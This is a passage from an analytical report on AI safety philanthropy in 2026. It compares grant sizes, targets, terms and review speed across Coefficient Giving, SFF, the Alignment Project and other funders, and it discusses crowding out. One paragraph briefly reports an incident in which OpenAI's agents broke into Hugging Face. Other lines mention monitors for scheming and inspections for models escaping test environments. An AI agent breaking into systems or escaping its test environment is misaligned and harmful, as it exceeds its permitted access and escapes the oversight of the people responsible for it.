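About $230 million of the $334 million, or 69%, goes to work on misalignment. If alignment counts as a foundation for other safety work, Resolution's award belongs under "many hazards" and the misalignment share falls to 21%. The type of funding is much less open to dispute, because all five awards help an organisation start, continue or grow rather than paying for a single study.

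Resolution's listed founders include Geoffrey Irving, former chief scientist of the AI Security Institute, and two colleagues from the institute's alignment team, which ran the Alignment Project. The others come from Timaeus, a research group that applies singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how models learn, to alignment. Part of the British government's capacity has therefore moved to an American-funded nonprofit. The institute has not said whether these departures are why the Alignment Project's second round did not open.

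Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base of $108 million and a further $52 million that depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing it needs. Resolution will pass on a small part of the base to outside alignment researchers and to shared infrastructure. Coefficient Giving is its only funder so far, and confirmed the grant six weeks after their first conversation. Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026) puts the sum at around four times Elon Musk's gifts to OpenAI when it launched as a nonprofit.

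Resolution wants to bring rigorous alignment research closer to the speed and resources of the leading AI companies. Its researchers will use AI systems to help develop theory, partly because they can check a proof, whereas a model's test score can rise without the model becoming safer. They will also run small and medium-sized experiments, but won't train large models. Resolution would consider evidence that alignment is very hard a useful result. Such evidence would matter to governments as well as engineers, which is one reason to mark Resolution's target as doubtful.

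Redwood's narrow focus has already proved useful in an emergency. Its chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, helped with an independent investigation of the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Coefficient Giving had funded people who understood how agents misbehave, and they were available for an incident that no project plan had covered.

Epoch AI, which collects data on AI models and runs benchmarks, serves almost everyone who works on AI policy or safety. It will use its $68 million grant from Coefficient Giving, more than double what the funder gave it over the previous four years, to roughly triple its capacity and add research on the economics of AI. Coefficient Giving approved the first $10 million for the mathematicians' institute 12 days after it first spoke to Tsimerman, a Fields medalist.

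### How much goes to people, organisations and policy

Coefficient Giving does not publish how it divides its AI money between research and capacity, but its 2025 figures allow a rough estimate. The public lists of the two funds total $409.3 million for that year. If they include all of the technical team's $157 million, the remaining $252 million (62%) paid for other things, such as training, organisations, policy and information security.

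The 62% is probably too high for people, organisations and policy alone, because outsiders do not know how much went to security and the Opportunities Fund may include work on risks other than AI. Counting only the Opportunities Fund, which appears to hold much of the capacity-building work, gives $85 million, or 21%. The 62% could also be too low, because a technical grant can pay for a whole team. If the technical total includes FAR.AI's $28.7 million award of September 2025, moving that award to capacity would add seven percentage points. The share for 2025 is therefore between about 21% and 69%, depending on what counts as capacity. Errors in the list matter less. The $12 million that disappeared from the Opportunities Fund's total in autumn 2026 changes the 62% by about one point.

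The missing grants matter much more for 2026, because how the three of them are classified affects the answer more than anything in the 88 grants that Coefficient Giving has published. Suppose 62% of the $286.9 million on this year's lists also pays for people, organisations and policy. Counting the three unlisted awards as alignment research would cut that share to about 34%, and counting them as new or growing organisations would raise it to about 79%.

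Technical research has taken a growing share of Coefficient Giving's AI funding, though the exact share is less certain. It was about 27% in 2024 and 45% in 2025, if the published figures use the same categories. When Coefficient Giving began funding AI safety in 2015, the field was tiny, so it paid mainly for training and early research centres. By early 2025, its technical team believed that good research directions existed and that the work was short of money and talent. The common view of philanthropy therefore described Coefficient Giving better a few years ago than it does now.

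### Calls for trainers and founders

Coefficient Giving funds general capacity through a standing request for proposals, *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI*. It covers projects that bring new people into the field, support those already there, or add to public discussion of transformative AI, such as courses, conferences, local groups, career advice, podcasts and coworking spaces. The programme supports training for alignment research, model evaluation, policy, information security and economics, so it addresses many hazards.

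Coefficient Giving's capacity-building call mostly excludes research. A university laboratory could win money to host a fellowship programme, but would be unlikely to get general funding for its own studies. Coefficient Giving acknowledges that the line between research and capacity building is unclear and expects many grants to combine the two. There is no fixed award, but the average is around $300,000 and support often runs for several years, according to *Open call*, a UC Santa Cruz notice for the university's researchers. Applicants can expect a decision within three months. Policy work has a separate call, which accepts proposals for research and training but excludes anything without major relevance to catastrophic risks from AI.

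The best example of the programme's success is MATS, which trains people for careers in AI safety research. Coefficient Giving first funded it in 2019, with $250,000, when people connected with a Stanford student initiative were running it as a side project. The first cohort had five fellows, and MATS had no permanent full-time staff. It now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 scholars each, and reports that more than 80% of its alumni work full time in AI safety and security.

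This is impressive growth, but the 80% does not measure MATS's effect. MATS admits only 4–7% of applicants, who are talented and already keen to do this work, and many would have found another way in. Comparing them with applicants who narrowly missed a place would be more informative. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, tells the story of MATS in his letter and discloses that his wife works there.

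People trained in AI safety need organisations to employ them, and in September 2026 Coefficient Giving began advertising for founders. Its *Project Tailwind* argues that AI has had almost no equivalent of the accident investigators in aviation, trial regulators in medicine and independent auditors in finance, and that a shortage of talented founders is the main obstacle to building such institutions. The project includes scouts, pitch days and a bounty for anyone who refers a successful founder. Grants start at $200,000 for an idea and can exceed $200 million for an organisation ready to expand.

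Tailwind accepts only work on catastrophic risks from AI, but a founder could tackle one hazard or many. In spring 2026 Coefficient Giving gave examples of organisations it thought should exist, including one to score AI companies, more outside auditors, and projects on verifying agreements about AI. These are mostly general capacity, though an auditor of biological safeguards would be a lasting institution focused on one hazard.

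Helping to start an organisation takes far more staff time per dollar than answering applications, because a grantmaker has to identify a gap, design a project and persuade someone to lead it. Coefficient Giving closed one of its open calls to make time for this work. It told potential recruits that a new AI grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in grants in the first year, and that hiring one fewer grantmaker usually meant the money would go unspent for another year.

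One reader, who had sometimes evaluated grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), doubted this. He named five established groups that could each absorb another $10 million, and pointed out that SFF's temporary evaluators gave millions to such groups after a month or two of work. He argued that either this method was good enough for Coefficient Giving to copy or SFF was doing harm. A senior grantmaker replied that a good group might still have a funding gap because it wanted a wider mix of funders, because its next project fell below Coefficient Giving's standard, or because staff had not had time to reassess it. Outsiders cannot tell which of these reasonable explanations applies to a given group. The grantmaker also said that most new staff on his team would develop strategy and look for founders, whereas SFF, as far as he knew, almost always chose among the applications it received.

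### How the Survival and Flourishing Fund turns judgements into grants

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has a small permanent staff and relies on part-time evaluators called recommenders. It combines their opinions using a procedure called the S-Process. Each recommender draws a curve for every application they consider worth funding, showing the value of the next dollar at each level of funding. Most curves slope downward because the first $100,000 usually does more good than the fifth.

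Suppose a recommender scores the first dollar for group A at 10, and the score falls steadily to zero at $300,000. Group B's score starts at 6 and falls steadily to zero at $600,000. If the recommender has $250,000 to allocate, the first $120,000 goes to A, which brings A's score down to 6. The remaining $130,000 is split so that the two scores stay equal as they fall. A ends with $150,000 and B with $100,000, and the next dollar would score 5 for either group.

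The funder draws similar curves for the recommenders to specify how much he values letting each of them direct the next dollar. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) lists what the recommenders would have funded beyond the $34.92 million that Jaan Tallinn expected to distribute that year. Other donors can use this list to choose grants.

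Recommenders do not vote, so one enthusiastic recommender can secure funding for a project that the others would reject. This suits unusual ideas and new groups, but it also makes the outcome depend on a few people with little time. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who has been a recommender several times, wrote in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* that he worked well beyond the required hours and still could not seriously investigate every promising application, so he relied heavily on rules of thumb.

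Applicants usually have to win a quick grant before recommenders evaluate their applications. About 40 people, called speculators, make these grants between rounds, each with a budget of roughly $400,000 to $500,000. A quick grant guarantees a place in the next round, and more than 95% of the applications that recommenders evaluated in past rounds had one.

### The 2026 main round

SFF expected to recommend between $14 million and $28 million in its 2026 main round but recommended $63.13 million, in 115 grants to 114 organisations. The average grant was about $549,000, close to the AI Safety Fund's average in its second round. Tallinn is providing $34.1 million and Dustin Moskovitz $29 million. Moskovitz, one of Coefficient Giving's main donors, is the first person to join Tallinn in funding an SFF round.

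The round had three tracks, each with its own recommenders. The table gives SFF's planned budgets (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2026) and the results that Manifund recorded.

| Track | Recommenders | Planned | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 6 | $10–20 million | $13.49 million |
| Freedom | 3 | $2–4 million | $31.22 million |
| Fairness | 3 | $2–4 million | $8.02 million |
| "Synthetic Mean Recommender" | None | None | $10.4 million |

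The Survival and Flourishing Fund's Main Track covers anything that might help humanity survive and flourish. Freedom Track recommenders look for ways to prevent AI from concentrating authority in a few hands, and to protect free speech, privacy, property and self-government. Fairness Track recommenders want AI to strengthen people with little power, which includes resisting monopolies and giving poorer countries more say in how AI develops. Shapira (2026), a Main Track recommender, explains these aims in *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!* The "Synthetic Mean Recommender" is an artificial recommender that averages the human ones.

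The Freedom Track directed almost half the money, about eight times the top of its planned budget. The planned budgets were only estimates, and the track probably exceeded its own because at least one funder chose to defer heavily to its recommenders. Concentration of authority is close to a single hazard, in which someone uses AI to seize or entrench power. But every eligible application went to all three tracks, so a track's total shows which recommenders directed the money, not what it funded. The Freedom recommenders could have funded an alignment laboratory if they thought it served freedom.

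Tallinn's published priorities are a better guide to what the grants target. Shapira divides them into restrictive efforts, such as certificates for large data centres, speed limits on training, liability laws and off-switches, and constructive ones, such as hardware controls on AI and better human intelligence. A law that limits training would reduce the chance of misalignment, misuse and accidents, so most of this work targets many hazards, and much of it is policy. As a partial check, *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* puts 86% of that year's money in AI and 7% in biosecurity, so only a small part clearly concerned biological threats. The 86% includes policy, alignment and all other AI work, so it doesn't show how much went to specific AI hazards.

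SFF also offers prizes, which few other funders do. It has offered between $5 million and $20 million to groups that arrange for competing AI companies to inspect each other for security failures, such as models escaping their test environments. Because a prize pays only for results, it suits groups that already have money and does little for a founder who must hire people before starting work.

Survival and Flourishing Corp, which runs SFF's rounds, declined in 2026 to process some grants that recommenders had backed. Its chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, acknowledged that this caused confusion, delays and a backlash from some evaluators. The company says it does not want to support people who promote violence, or to fund work that would foreseeably inflame public debate about AI. It asked nine outside organisations for non-binding opinions on 30 to 35 proposed grants. One of them, FAR.AI,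 lists SFF among its supporters. In October SFF withdrew a grant from one researcher because of his public statements. Funders may reasonably refuse to be associated with such conduct, but recipients can't rely on an SFF recommendation as they could on a signed contract.

### Smaller funds

The remaining philanthropic funds are smaller than Coefficient Giving, but several expect to outspend both Schmidt Sciences and the AI Safety Fund this year. The table's figures come mostly from Manifund's profiles, and some include causes other than AI.

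| Fund | Money | Target | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longview Philanthropy | Over $75 million directed in 2025 | Mixed | Advice to large donors, pooled funds |
| Macroscopic | Up to $100 million in 2026 | Mixed | Grants of $100,000 to $15 million |
| Astralis Foundation | Over $60 million raised by August 2026 | Many hazards | Organisations and policy work |
| Lightcone Commons | About $45 million expected in the first round | Mixed | Any |
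| GTR AI Safety Fund | €50 million over three to seven years | Many hazards | People and young organisations |
| BlueDot Impact | $9.15 million by November 2026 | Many hazards | Small grants to people |
| Transformative AI Fund | About $0.9 million to start | Many hazards | Early grants, mostly $10,000 to $150,000 |

Longview Philanthropy mainly advises wealthy donors. Its Frontier AI Fund supported 18 organisations in its first nine months. Longview also ran the Emerging Challenges Fund, which was open to donors of any size and, according to Longview, received $1.5 million from 2,171 people in 2025, an average of about $690 each. Longview is now closing that fund, so small donors will lose one of the easiest ways to contribute to a professionally managed fund.

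Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, works on preventing misuse of AI, on the welfare of AI systems and on cooperation between them. Astralis funds safety and governance capacity in Europe and Asia, including China. It takes no money from major AI companies or their employees, and says no donor dominates its budget. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026), a call issued jointly with Macroscopic, offers about $10 million for work on what countries other than the United States and China can do about AI safety. Most grants will be between $100,000 and $2 million. A project might help a country use its place in the chip supply chain as leverage, or verify agreements as a neutral party. Either kind of project could reduce many hazards, although a government might use supply-chain leverage mainly for commercial gain.

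BlueDot gives the smallest grants. Its 1,181 "rapid grants" averaged about $3,000, enough for travel, an event or a little computing. Its 95 career transition grants averaged about $59,000 and paid people to move into AI safety or biosecurity full time. Coefficient Giving, which lacks staff time, handed its own career-change programme to BlueDot in September 2026 and now pays BlueDot to choose the individuals. This field-building is hard to evaluate because a $3,000 grant is too small to justify much follow-up.

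The Long-Term Future Fund served much the same people. It gave around $5–6 million a year until 2024 but recorded only $1.2 million in 2025, and it closed in August 2026. Its managers partly blamed institutional friction over grants to individuals, companies and groups close to politics. EA Funds, the charity that ran it, started the Transformative AI Fund to replace it, with about $0.9 million of the remaining money. EA Funds (2026) argues that large grants to established organisations depend on earlier small ones, and that a fund open to anyone finds projects its staff would not have thought to request. The history of MATS supports the argument, but the new fund had published no grants three months after its launch.

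Most of the old fund's remaining money went to the first round of Lightcone Commons, a platform that runs a simplified version of the S-Process for many donors at once. The other donors include Tallinn and Moskovitz. Nonprofits, companies and individuals can apply by answering only four questions. Funders can follow evaluators they trust, bring their own, or choose projects directly, and those with overlapping preferences share the cost. *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the fee as 5%, of which 2% goes to the evaluators, including Mowshowitz himself. The platform had published no list of winners by 1 November, so the mix of targets is unknown.

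### Named hazards, paid for as organisations

A large part of philanthropic funding does not go to general capacity. Resolution, Redwood and Coefficient Giving's biosecurity programme account for about $380 million in 2026, roughly a third of what Coefficient Giving will commit to AI and biosecurity this year. The $380 million excludes other grants for alignment research. The fraction is rough because $52 million of Resolution's grant is conditional and both annual totals are minimums.

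Some of the biosecurity money is only loosely connected to AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 428* announced that Coefficient Giving was inviting proposals in April 2026 on protective equipment, clean air, risks where AI meets biology, biosecurity policy and the training of specialists. Masks and clean air would also help against natural viruses. Without biosecurity, the named-hazard share falls to about 23%, which is still too large to treat as an exception.

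The view that philanthropies fund general capacity describes the form of their grants much better than their subject. Even the biosecurity call offers money to build up a profession. Coefficient Giving gave the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, an American policy group, $4.6 million over two years. Longterm Wiki records the grant as general support, so the commission can spend it as it judges best, but all its work concerns biological threats. A government or company that wanted the same expertise would usually buy a defined study from people who already had jobs.

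Coefficient Giving also funds societal resilience. In 2026 it invited proposals on global health and wellbeing in an era of transformative AI. The call is for work that prepares society for AI's effects, which Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) advises faculty to distinguish from tools that use AI to improve health. Awards range from less than $100,000 to more than $1 million, and new organisations can apply.

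The survival of these organisations depends on a few fortunes, some of which rise and fall with AI companies. Tallinn led an early investment round in Anthropic and is one of its largest shareholders, according to Shapira. By default Coefficient Giving keeps no stake in the AI safety companies it invests in, but that rule doesn't cover its donors' own wealth. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026), Manifund's founder Austin Chen asks what would happen if the leading AI companies lost 80% of their value within two years, and suspects that both Tallinn and Moskovitz are heavily exposed. One person he consulted reported an AI model's estimate of a 10% chance of such a crash, but would have guessed higher. Another thought the loss might matter less because safety funding would be less urgent if AI progress had stalled. A crash could still hurt Resolution, which has one funder and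 plans to look for others only after its first successes.

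## The portfolios compared: amounts, targets, terms and speed

In August 2026 Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to AI work, an average of about $11 million a day. The AI Safety Fund has received little more than $10 million since it began in 2023. Such figures are hard to compare because some cover a year and others a programme's whole life, and some funders have paid while others have only promised.

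The next table lists the programmes that publish terms for applicants. *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Projects* (Cummings, 2026) gives the value of OpenAI's £5.6 million for the Alignment Project as $7.5 million, and the other sums in pounds are converted at the same rate, $1.34 to the pound. A dash marks a term that doesn't apply or could not be found as of November 2026.

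| Programme | Money and status | Awards | Main target | Main form | Largest award | Length | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic AI Safety Grants | Up to $5.4m, awarded once | 20 | Sectors | Projects | $268,000 | 1 year | British-led organisations |
| Challenge Fund | $6.7m, offered | – | Mixed | Projects | $268,000 | – | Universities, nonprofits |
| Alignment Project | $36.2m, awarded once | 60 | Misalignment (disputable) | Projects | $1.34m | 4–24 months | Any research team |
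| AI Forge | – | – | Many hazards | Projects | About $1.5m | 1 year | American universities |
| AI Safety Fund | Over $10m since 2023 | 11 in second round | One hazard each | Projects | $600,000 | Up to 1 year | Institutions, individuals, some companies |
| Mercor | $5m, pledged | – | Mixed | Projects | – | – | American and British institutions |
| Schmidt Sciences, first round | $10m, awarded once | 27 | Many hazards | Projects | – | – | Researchers at institutions |
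| Schmidt Sciences, reasoning models | – | About 20 | Many hazards | Projects | $500,000 | 12–18 months | Researchers, research institutions |
| Schmidt Sciences, trustworthy AI | – | None announced | Mostly many hazards | Projects | Over $5m | 1–3 years | Researchers, research institutions |
| Joint call on interacting agents | Up to $10m, pledged | None announced | Many hazards | Projects | $1m | 1–2 years | Institutions, individuals |
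| Coefficient Giving, 2025 | $351m, committed, partly for several years | 232 on public lists | Mixed | Organisations | $160m (in 2026) | Often 2–3 years | Open calls, but staff find most grantees |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2026 | $63.1m, recommended | 115 | Many hazards | Organisations | – | – | Open application |
| Lightcone Commons | About $45m, expected | – | Mixed | Any | – | – | Organisations, individuals |
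| GTR AI Safety Fund | €50m, pledged over 3–7 years | – | Many hazards | People, young organisations | – | Up to several years | Individuals, young organisations |
| BlueDot Impact | $9.15m, awarded, nearly all in 2026 | 1,276 | Many hazards | Grants to people | $200,000 | – | Individuals, new projects |
| Transformative AI Fund | About $0.9m to start | None published | Many hazards | Early grants | Rarely over $300,000 | – | Individuals, organisations |

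The table leaves out the Astralis Foundation, Longview Philanthropy, Macroscopic and the OpenAI Foundation, four large funders that choose their own grantees and publish few terms. Their latest figures range from the over $60 million that Astralis had raised by August 2026 to the $130 million or more that the OpenAI Foundation plans for AI resilience.

Few of the amounts had been paid when they were announced. The 11 winners of the AI Safety Fund's second round had received their $5 million by the time the Frontier Model Forum named them. But the Alignment Project pays monthly in arrears, so its grantees had probably received very little of their $36.2 million when the AI Security Institute announced the awards. Recommended amounts can also fall after publication. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF's) total for 2026 fell by about $1.4 million within two weeks, according to Manifund.

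### Ratios and what they leave out

Coefficient Giving's AI commitments in 2025 were about 35 times the total the AI Safety Fund has received and about ten times the Alignment Project's £27 million. If its 2026 commitments exceed $1 billion, as expected, they will be at least 100 times the first amount and 28 times the second.

The first ratio compares one year of Coefficient Giving's commitments with three years of the AI Safety Fund. The fund has had a little over $3 million a year on average, so Coefficient Giving's 2025 commitments are about 100 times larger than the fund's yearly amount. But those commitments include awards that last several years. If they pay for two years of work on average, which is a guess, they are worth about $175 million a year and the ratio is nearer 50.

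Totals can also count pooled money twice. Schmidt Sciences described its contribution to the Alignment Project as building on its own safety programme (Schmidt Sciences (2025)), so the same money may appear in both programmes. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which a former BlackRock portfolio manager started in 2023 to fill urgent gaps, also backs the Alignment Project. It made $1.75 million of its 2025 grants through Manifund's platform, about 30% of the money the platform moved that year.

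Double counting barely changes the ratio between the largest funder and the others. Even if Coefficient Giving had funded all of BlueDot's grants, removing them would reduce its expected 2026 total by less than 1%. Double counting matters more when working out who paid. OpenAI supplied 21% of the Alignment Project, so taxpayers supplied at most 79%, or $28.7 million. Coefficient Giving's 2025 commitments were therefore at least 12 times the public money in the programme, compared with ten times if the whole programme is counted as public money.

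Grant totals also leave out what governments and companies spend on their own staff. Britain's extra £120 million (about $161 million) for the AI Security Institute is almost the same size as Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution, but only the Resolution grant appears in those totals.

Companies' spending on their own safety researchers is harder to measure because they don't publish it. A rough calculation from around 2023 put the total for Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and the start-up Conjecture at $19 million to $54 million a year, by multiplying a guess at the size of each safety team by twice the typical salary. Even the low annual figure is nearly twice the total the AI Safety Fund has ever received, and the three large companies have grown enormously since. Their grants are therefore a poor measure of how much they spend on safety, though they do give a good idea of how much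 the companies let outsiders decide what to study.

### How far the totals have moved

The Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that promotes evidence-based giving, estimated that the whole field spent about $9 million on AI safety in 2017. By 2023, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) was giving about $46 million a year, about one and a half times as much as the second-largest funder, SFF, which gave about $30 million. In 2025, Coefficient Giving committed ten times as much as SFF recommended.

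Open Philanthropy had spent about $336 million in total on AI safety by about 2024, less than Coefficient Giving committed in August 2026 alone. The older count used a narrower definition of AI safety, so the comparison somewhat overstates the growth.

Other funders may now be catching up with Coefficient Giving. Manifund's estimates for the 13 funders it tracks add up to about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. Coefficient Giving's share falls from 72% to 54%, mainly because Manifund expects $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation and $200 million from Longview. Both estimates are uncertain, since the OpenAI Foundation has published no grants for AI resilience and Longview has taken down the page that gave its $200 million target. The 2025 total also omits Astralis, which was already making grants.

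### Targets, with alignment counted both ways

Whether governments and philanthropists differ in what they target depends mostly on how alignment research is classified. The table below uses the earlier counts for four programmes and Coefficient Giving's five large awards to show the share that targets one hazard. The first column of percentages counts alignment research as work on misalignment, and the second counts it as general capacity. Both columns count Apollo Research's monitors for scheming as work on misalignment, along with research on controlling systems that may already be misaligned, such as Redwood Research's.

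| Awards | Alignment as one hazard | Alignment as general capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Systemic AI Safety Grants (20) | 35% | 35% |
| Alignment Project (60) | 100% | 0% |
| AI Safety Fund, second round (11) | 64% | 64% |
| Schmidt Sciences, first round (27) | 33% | 22% |
| All 118 awards | 70% | 17% |
| Coefficient Giving, five large awards, by money | 69% | 21% |

Doubtful studies of interacting agents count as one hazard where earlier tables put them there, and Schmidt Sciences' three count the same way.

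Depending on how the grants are classified, the hazard-specific share of the two British programmes' combined awards is either 84% or 9%. By money, the share is either about 92% or about 5%, if each systemic grant was worth the maximum. The same 80 grants can therefore be cited as evidence that governments fund work on specific hazards or that they fund foundational work.

The hazard-specific share of the Alignment Project is above zero, because its call included control research, but below 100%, because several of its projects would help with other hazards. Sorting all 60 projects by what they will produce would give a better figure. If a third of them concerned misalignment alone, the share for the two British programmes would be 34%.

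The AI Safety Fund, the companies' joint programme, is the only one of the four whose awards mostly target one hazard under both definitions, so the common view is right about industry. It is right about the British government's grants only if alignment counts as a hazard. On that definition, Coefficient Giving's largest awards are hazard-specific too, which contradicts the common view of philanthropy.

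### Terms, and which difference is larger

All 118 awards in the four programmes fund projects, while all five of Coefficient Giving's large awards fund the start, continuation or expansion of an organisation. These counts are the same however alignment is defined, so the difference in how funders pay is larger and more certain than the difference in what they target.

The gap affects what a grantee can afford. According to their tax returns, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Redwood Research, two American safety nonprofits, spent 1.6 and 3.3 times as much in total as they did on wages. So it is reasonable to assume that a researcher costs about twice their salary, or $300,000 a year for someone paid $150,000.

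On that basis, the largest systemic safety grant pays for less than one researcher for a year, and the largest AI Safety Fund award pays for two. Schmidt Sciences' 2025 call on reasoning models, *Safety in the Inference-Time Compute Paradigm*, offered up to $500,000 for 12 to 18 months, enough for one or two people. A $5 million award under Schmidt Sciences' 2026 call could support five or six people for three years. FAR.AI's $28.7 million from Coefficient Giving could support about 32 people for three years, close to the size FAR.AI planned for its technical team.

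The 2026 Schmidt call therefore sits between the other project grants and Coefficient Giving's large awards.

Coefficient Giving's ordinary grants are less unusual than the five large awards suggest. In Open Philanthropy's grants database, as of about 2024, the median AI safety grant was $257,000, slightly below the cap on a British systemic safety grant, while a few very large awards raised the average to $1.67 million. Many of the smaller grants probably paid for projects, as nearly half of FAR.AI's grants did, although those made up very little of its funding. Coefficient Giving's concentration in large awards is also recent, since most of its catastrophic-risk grants of more than $20 million date from 2026.

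The British government also builds organisations, but it does so by hiring staff itself or funding national facilities, which does little for a researcher who wants to found an independent group. The difference in funding terms is therefore greater for money that goes to outsiders than for public spending as a whole.

Grant size alone does not explain the difference. SFF's average grant in 2026 was about $549,000, slightly less than the Alignment Project's average of about $600,000. But the Alignment Project pays after grantees have met agreed milestones, while SFF often gives general support, which a young organisation could use for rent, a first employee or a change of plan.

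### How long applicants wait

The winners of the AI Safety Fund's biosecurity call became public almost 13 months after the call opened. In the next table, the wait runs from the application deadline where there was one. The end points differ because some funders publish the decision date and others only the announcement date.

| Programme | Start | End | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Fund, biosecurity call | Deadline, 20 January 2025 | Announcement, 11 December 2025 | 325 days |
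| Alignment Project | Deadline, 10 September 2025 | Announcement, 20 February 2026 | 163 days |
| SFF, 2026 main round | Deadline, 22 April 2026 | Publication, 30 September 2026 | 161 days |
| Schmidt Sciences, first round | Deadline, 8 November 2024 | Announcement, 11 February 2025 | 95 days |
| Systemic AI Safety Grants | Deadline, 26 November 2024 | Planned decision, end of January 2025 | About 66 days |
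| Challenge Fund | Application | Decision, on the stated timetable | 8–10 weeks |
| Coefficient Giving, Resolution | First conversation | Confirmation | 6 weeks |
| Coefficient Giving, mathematicians' institute | First conversation | Approval | 12 days |
| BlueDot, career transition grants | Application | Decision | 12 days on average |
| BlueDot, rapid grants | Application | Decision | 5 days on average |

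*Call for Proposals* (Jean-Charles, 2024) gives the Schmidt Sciences deadline, and Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details* gives the dates for the systemic grants.

The announcement dates may overstate how long reviewers took. The Alignment Project's timetable allowed a week to screen the first applications, four weeks for shortlisted applicants to work on full proposals, and three to five weeks for a decision, with results due by 19 November 2025. The government announced the results three months later, at the end of an international AI summit in India. It may have held the news for the summit, and applicants may have had their answers earlier. The institute may also have fallen behind, since it received more than 800 applications and would have had to assess over 100 a day to screen them in a week.

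The Forum announced the AI Safety Fund's winners after they had received their money, so some of the fund's 325 days also came after the decision. Schmidt Sciences took 95 days over its first round but had announced nothing for its trustworthy AI call 168 days after the May 2026 deadline. Both programmes changed hands during the wait, which is a likelier explanation for the delays than more careful assessment.

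Coefficient Giving chose to publicise the 12 days it took for the mathematicians' institute, where the applicant was a Fields medallist. It was that fast partly because it had removed steps, and a typical grant there now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Applicants to its open call on capacity building can wait up to three months, about as long as Schmidt Sciences' first applicants did and longer than the Alignment Project planned. Someone Coefficient Giving already wants to fund will get an answer much sooner than a stranger, who may get one no sooner than from a government.

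Slow review has benefits. An open competition lets a funder compare proposals and find people its staff have never met. Using many outside reviewers, as the systemic grants did, makes it harder for one official's enthusiasm or friendships to decide the result. Slow review also leaves time to help shortlisted applicants with their plans, as the Alignment Project did. The AI Safety Fund asked biosecurity applicants how they would handle findings that could help an attacker (AI Safety Fund), and an expert should review their answers.

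No funder has compared the results of its fast and slow grants, so it is unknown how much these benefits improve the research. Slow processes also miss problems. SFF withdrew one recommendation three days after publishing the results of a five-month round, because of the recipient's public statements.

The case for speed is strongest when a mistake would waste little money. A week of review by a professional could easily cost more than one of BlueDot's rapid grants. That reasoning does not apply to a $10 million grant, but a funder can limit the risk by paying only part of the money at first, as Coefficient Giving did with the mathematicians' institute. The conditional part of Resolution's award works in a similar way.

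Funders can also speed up a competition without dropping outside review. Schmidt Sciences asked for only 500 words at the first stage of its call on reasoning models, then invited some applicants to submit full proposals. SFF makes quick grants between rounds, and Lightcone Commons hopes that running a round every month will cut its average decision time to two or three weeks. A researcher whose salary ends in two months can wait that long, but could not have waited for most of the announcements in the table.

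## Whether one funder's money replaces another's

Funders differ more in how they pay than in what they pay for. A division of labour between them should affect a philanthropist's choices only if funders respond to one another. Suppose companies pay for most biology benchmarks and would pay for the next one if nobody else did. A philanthropist who paid for it first would mostly save the companies money. If the companies had already spent a fixed budget, the same grant would produce a benchmark that would not otherwise exist. Published lists of grants would look the same in both cases.

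Existing funding affects the value of a new grant even if other funders don't change their spending in response, because researchers learn less from a fifth virology benchmark than from the first. This is true whoever paid for the first four.

### The arithmetic of displacement

The extra money that a grant brings to a piece of work is:

additional money = own grant × (1 − share others would have paid) + money drawn in from others

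The table applies this to a grant of $1 million, with invented numbers.

| Case | Share others would have paid | Money drawn in | Additional money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full displacement | 100% | $0 | $1m × 0 + $0 = $0 |
| No displacement | 0% | $0 | $1m × 1 + $0 = $1m |
| Matching | 0% | $1m | $1m × 1 + $1m = $2m |

Most real grants probably fall between these cases. If others would have paid 40% of the cost of a project funded by a $1 million grant, and the grant attracts $100,000 from a new donor, the additional money is $700,000.

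Money "drawn in" by a grant is money that would not have come without it. If a donor matches a $1 million grant but would have given the project $800,000 anyway, the grant draws in only $200,000, and the additional money is $1.2 million instead of $2 million. Announcements of matching gifts seldom make this distinction.

The formula covers one piece of work, but a philanthropist may care about the whole field. Suppose the philanthropist pays for a $1 million project to which others would have given $800,000. The grant adds $200,000 to the project and frees $800,000 of the others' money. The field gains another $600,000 if they spend three-quarters of that on other AI safety work, but nothing more if the money goes back to a finance ministry or into a company's next data centre. Displacement therefore does much less damage when the funder who saves money cares only about AI safety.

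### Charities that win government grants

Economists call the displacement of one funder's money by another's "crowding out" and have studied it closely among charities. *Is crowding out due entirely to fundraising?* (Andreoni and Payne, 2011) used the 1985 to 2002 tax returns of 8,062 American charities, which worked mainly on human services, housing, food and employment.

Comparing grants with donations can hide displacement, because an event such as a hurricane makes both governments and households give more to the same charities. The two can then rise together even if each grant discourages some donors. Economists correct for this by using only the changes in grants whose causes don't also affect donations directly. In an earlier study, Payne found no displacement without this correction and about 50% with it.

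Andreoni and Payne estimated that a $1,000 government grant to a charity reduced private donations by $727. Donors hardly reacted to the grant itself and, if anything, gave $45 more, but charities cut their fundraising by $137, which cost them $772 in gifts. A charity was left with $273 more in income, or $410 more to spend on its work once the saving on fundraising is included. The estimate depends partly on the sample of charities. Andreoni and Payne left environmental and youth charities out of their main analysis because including them made the results extreme.

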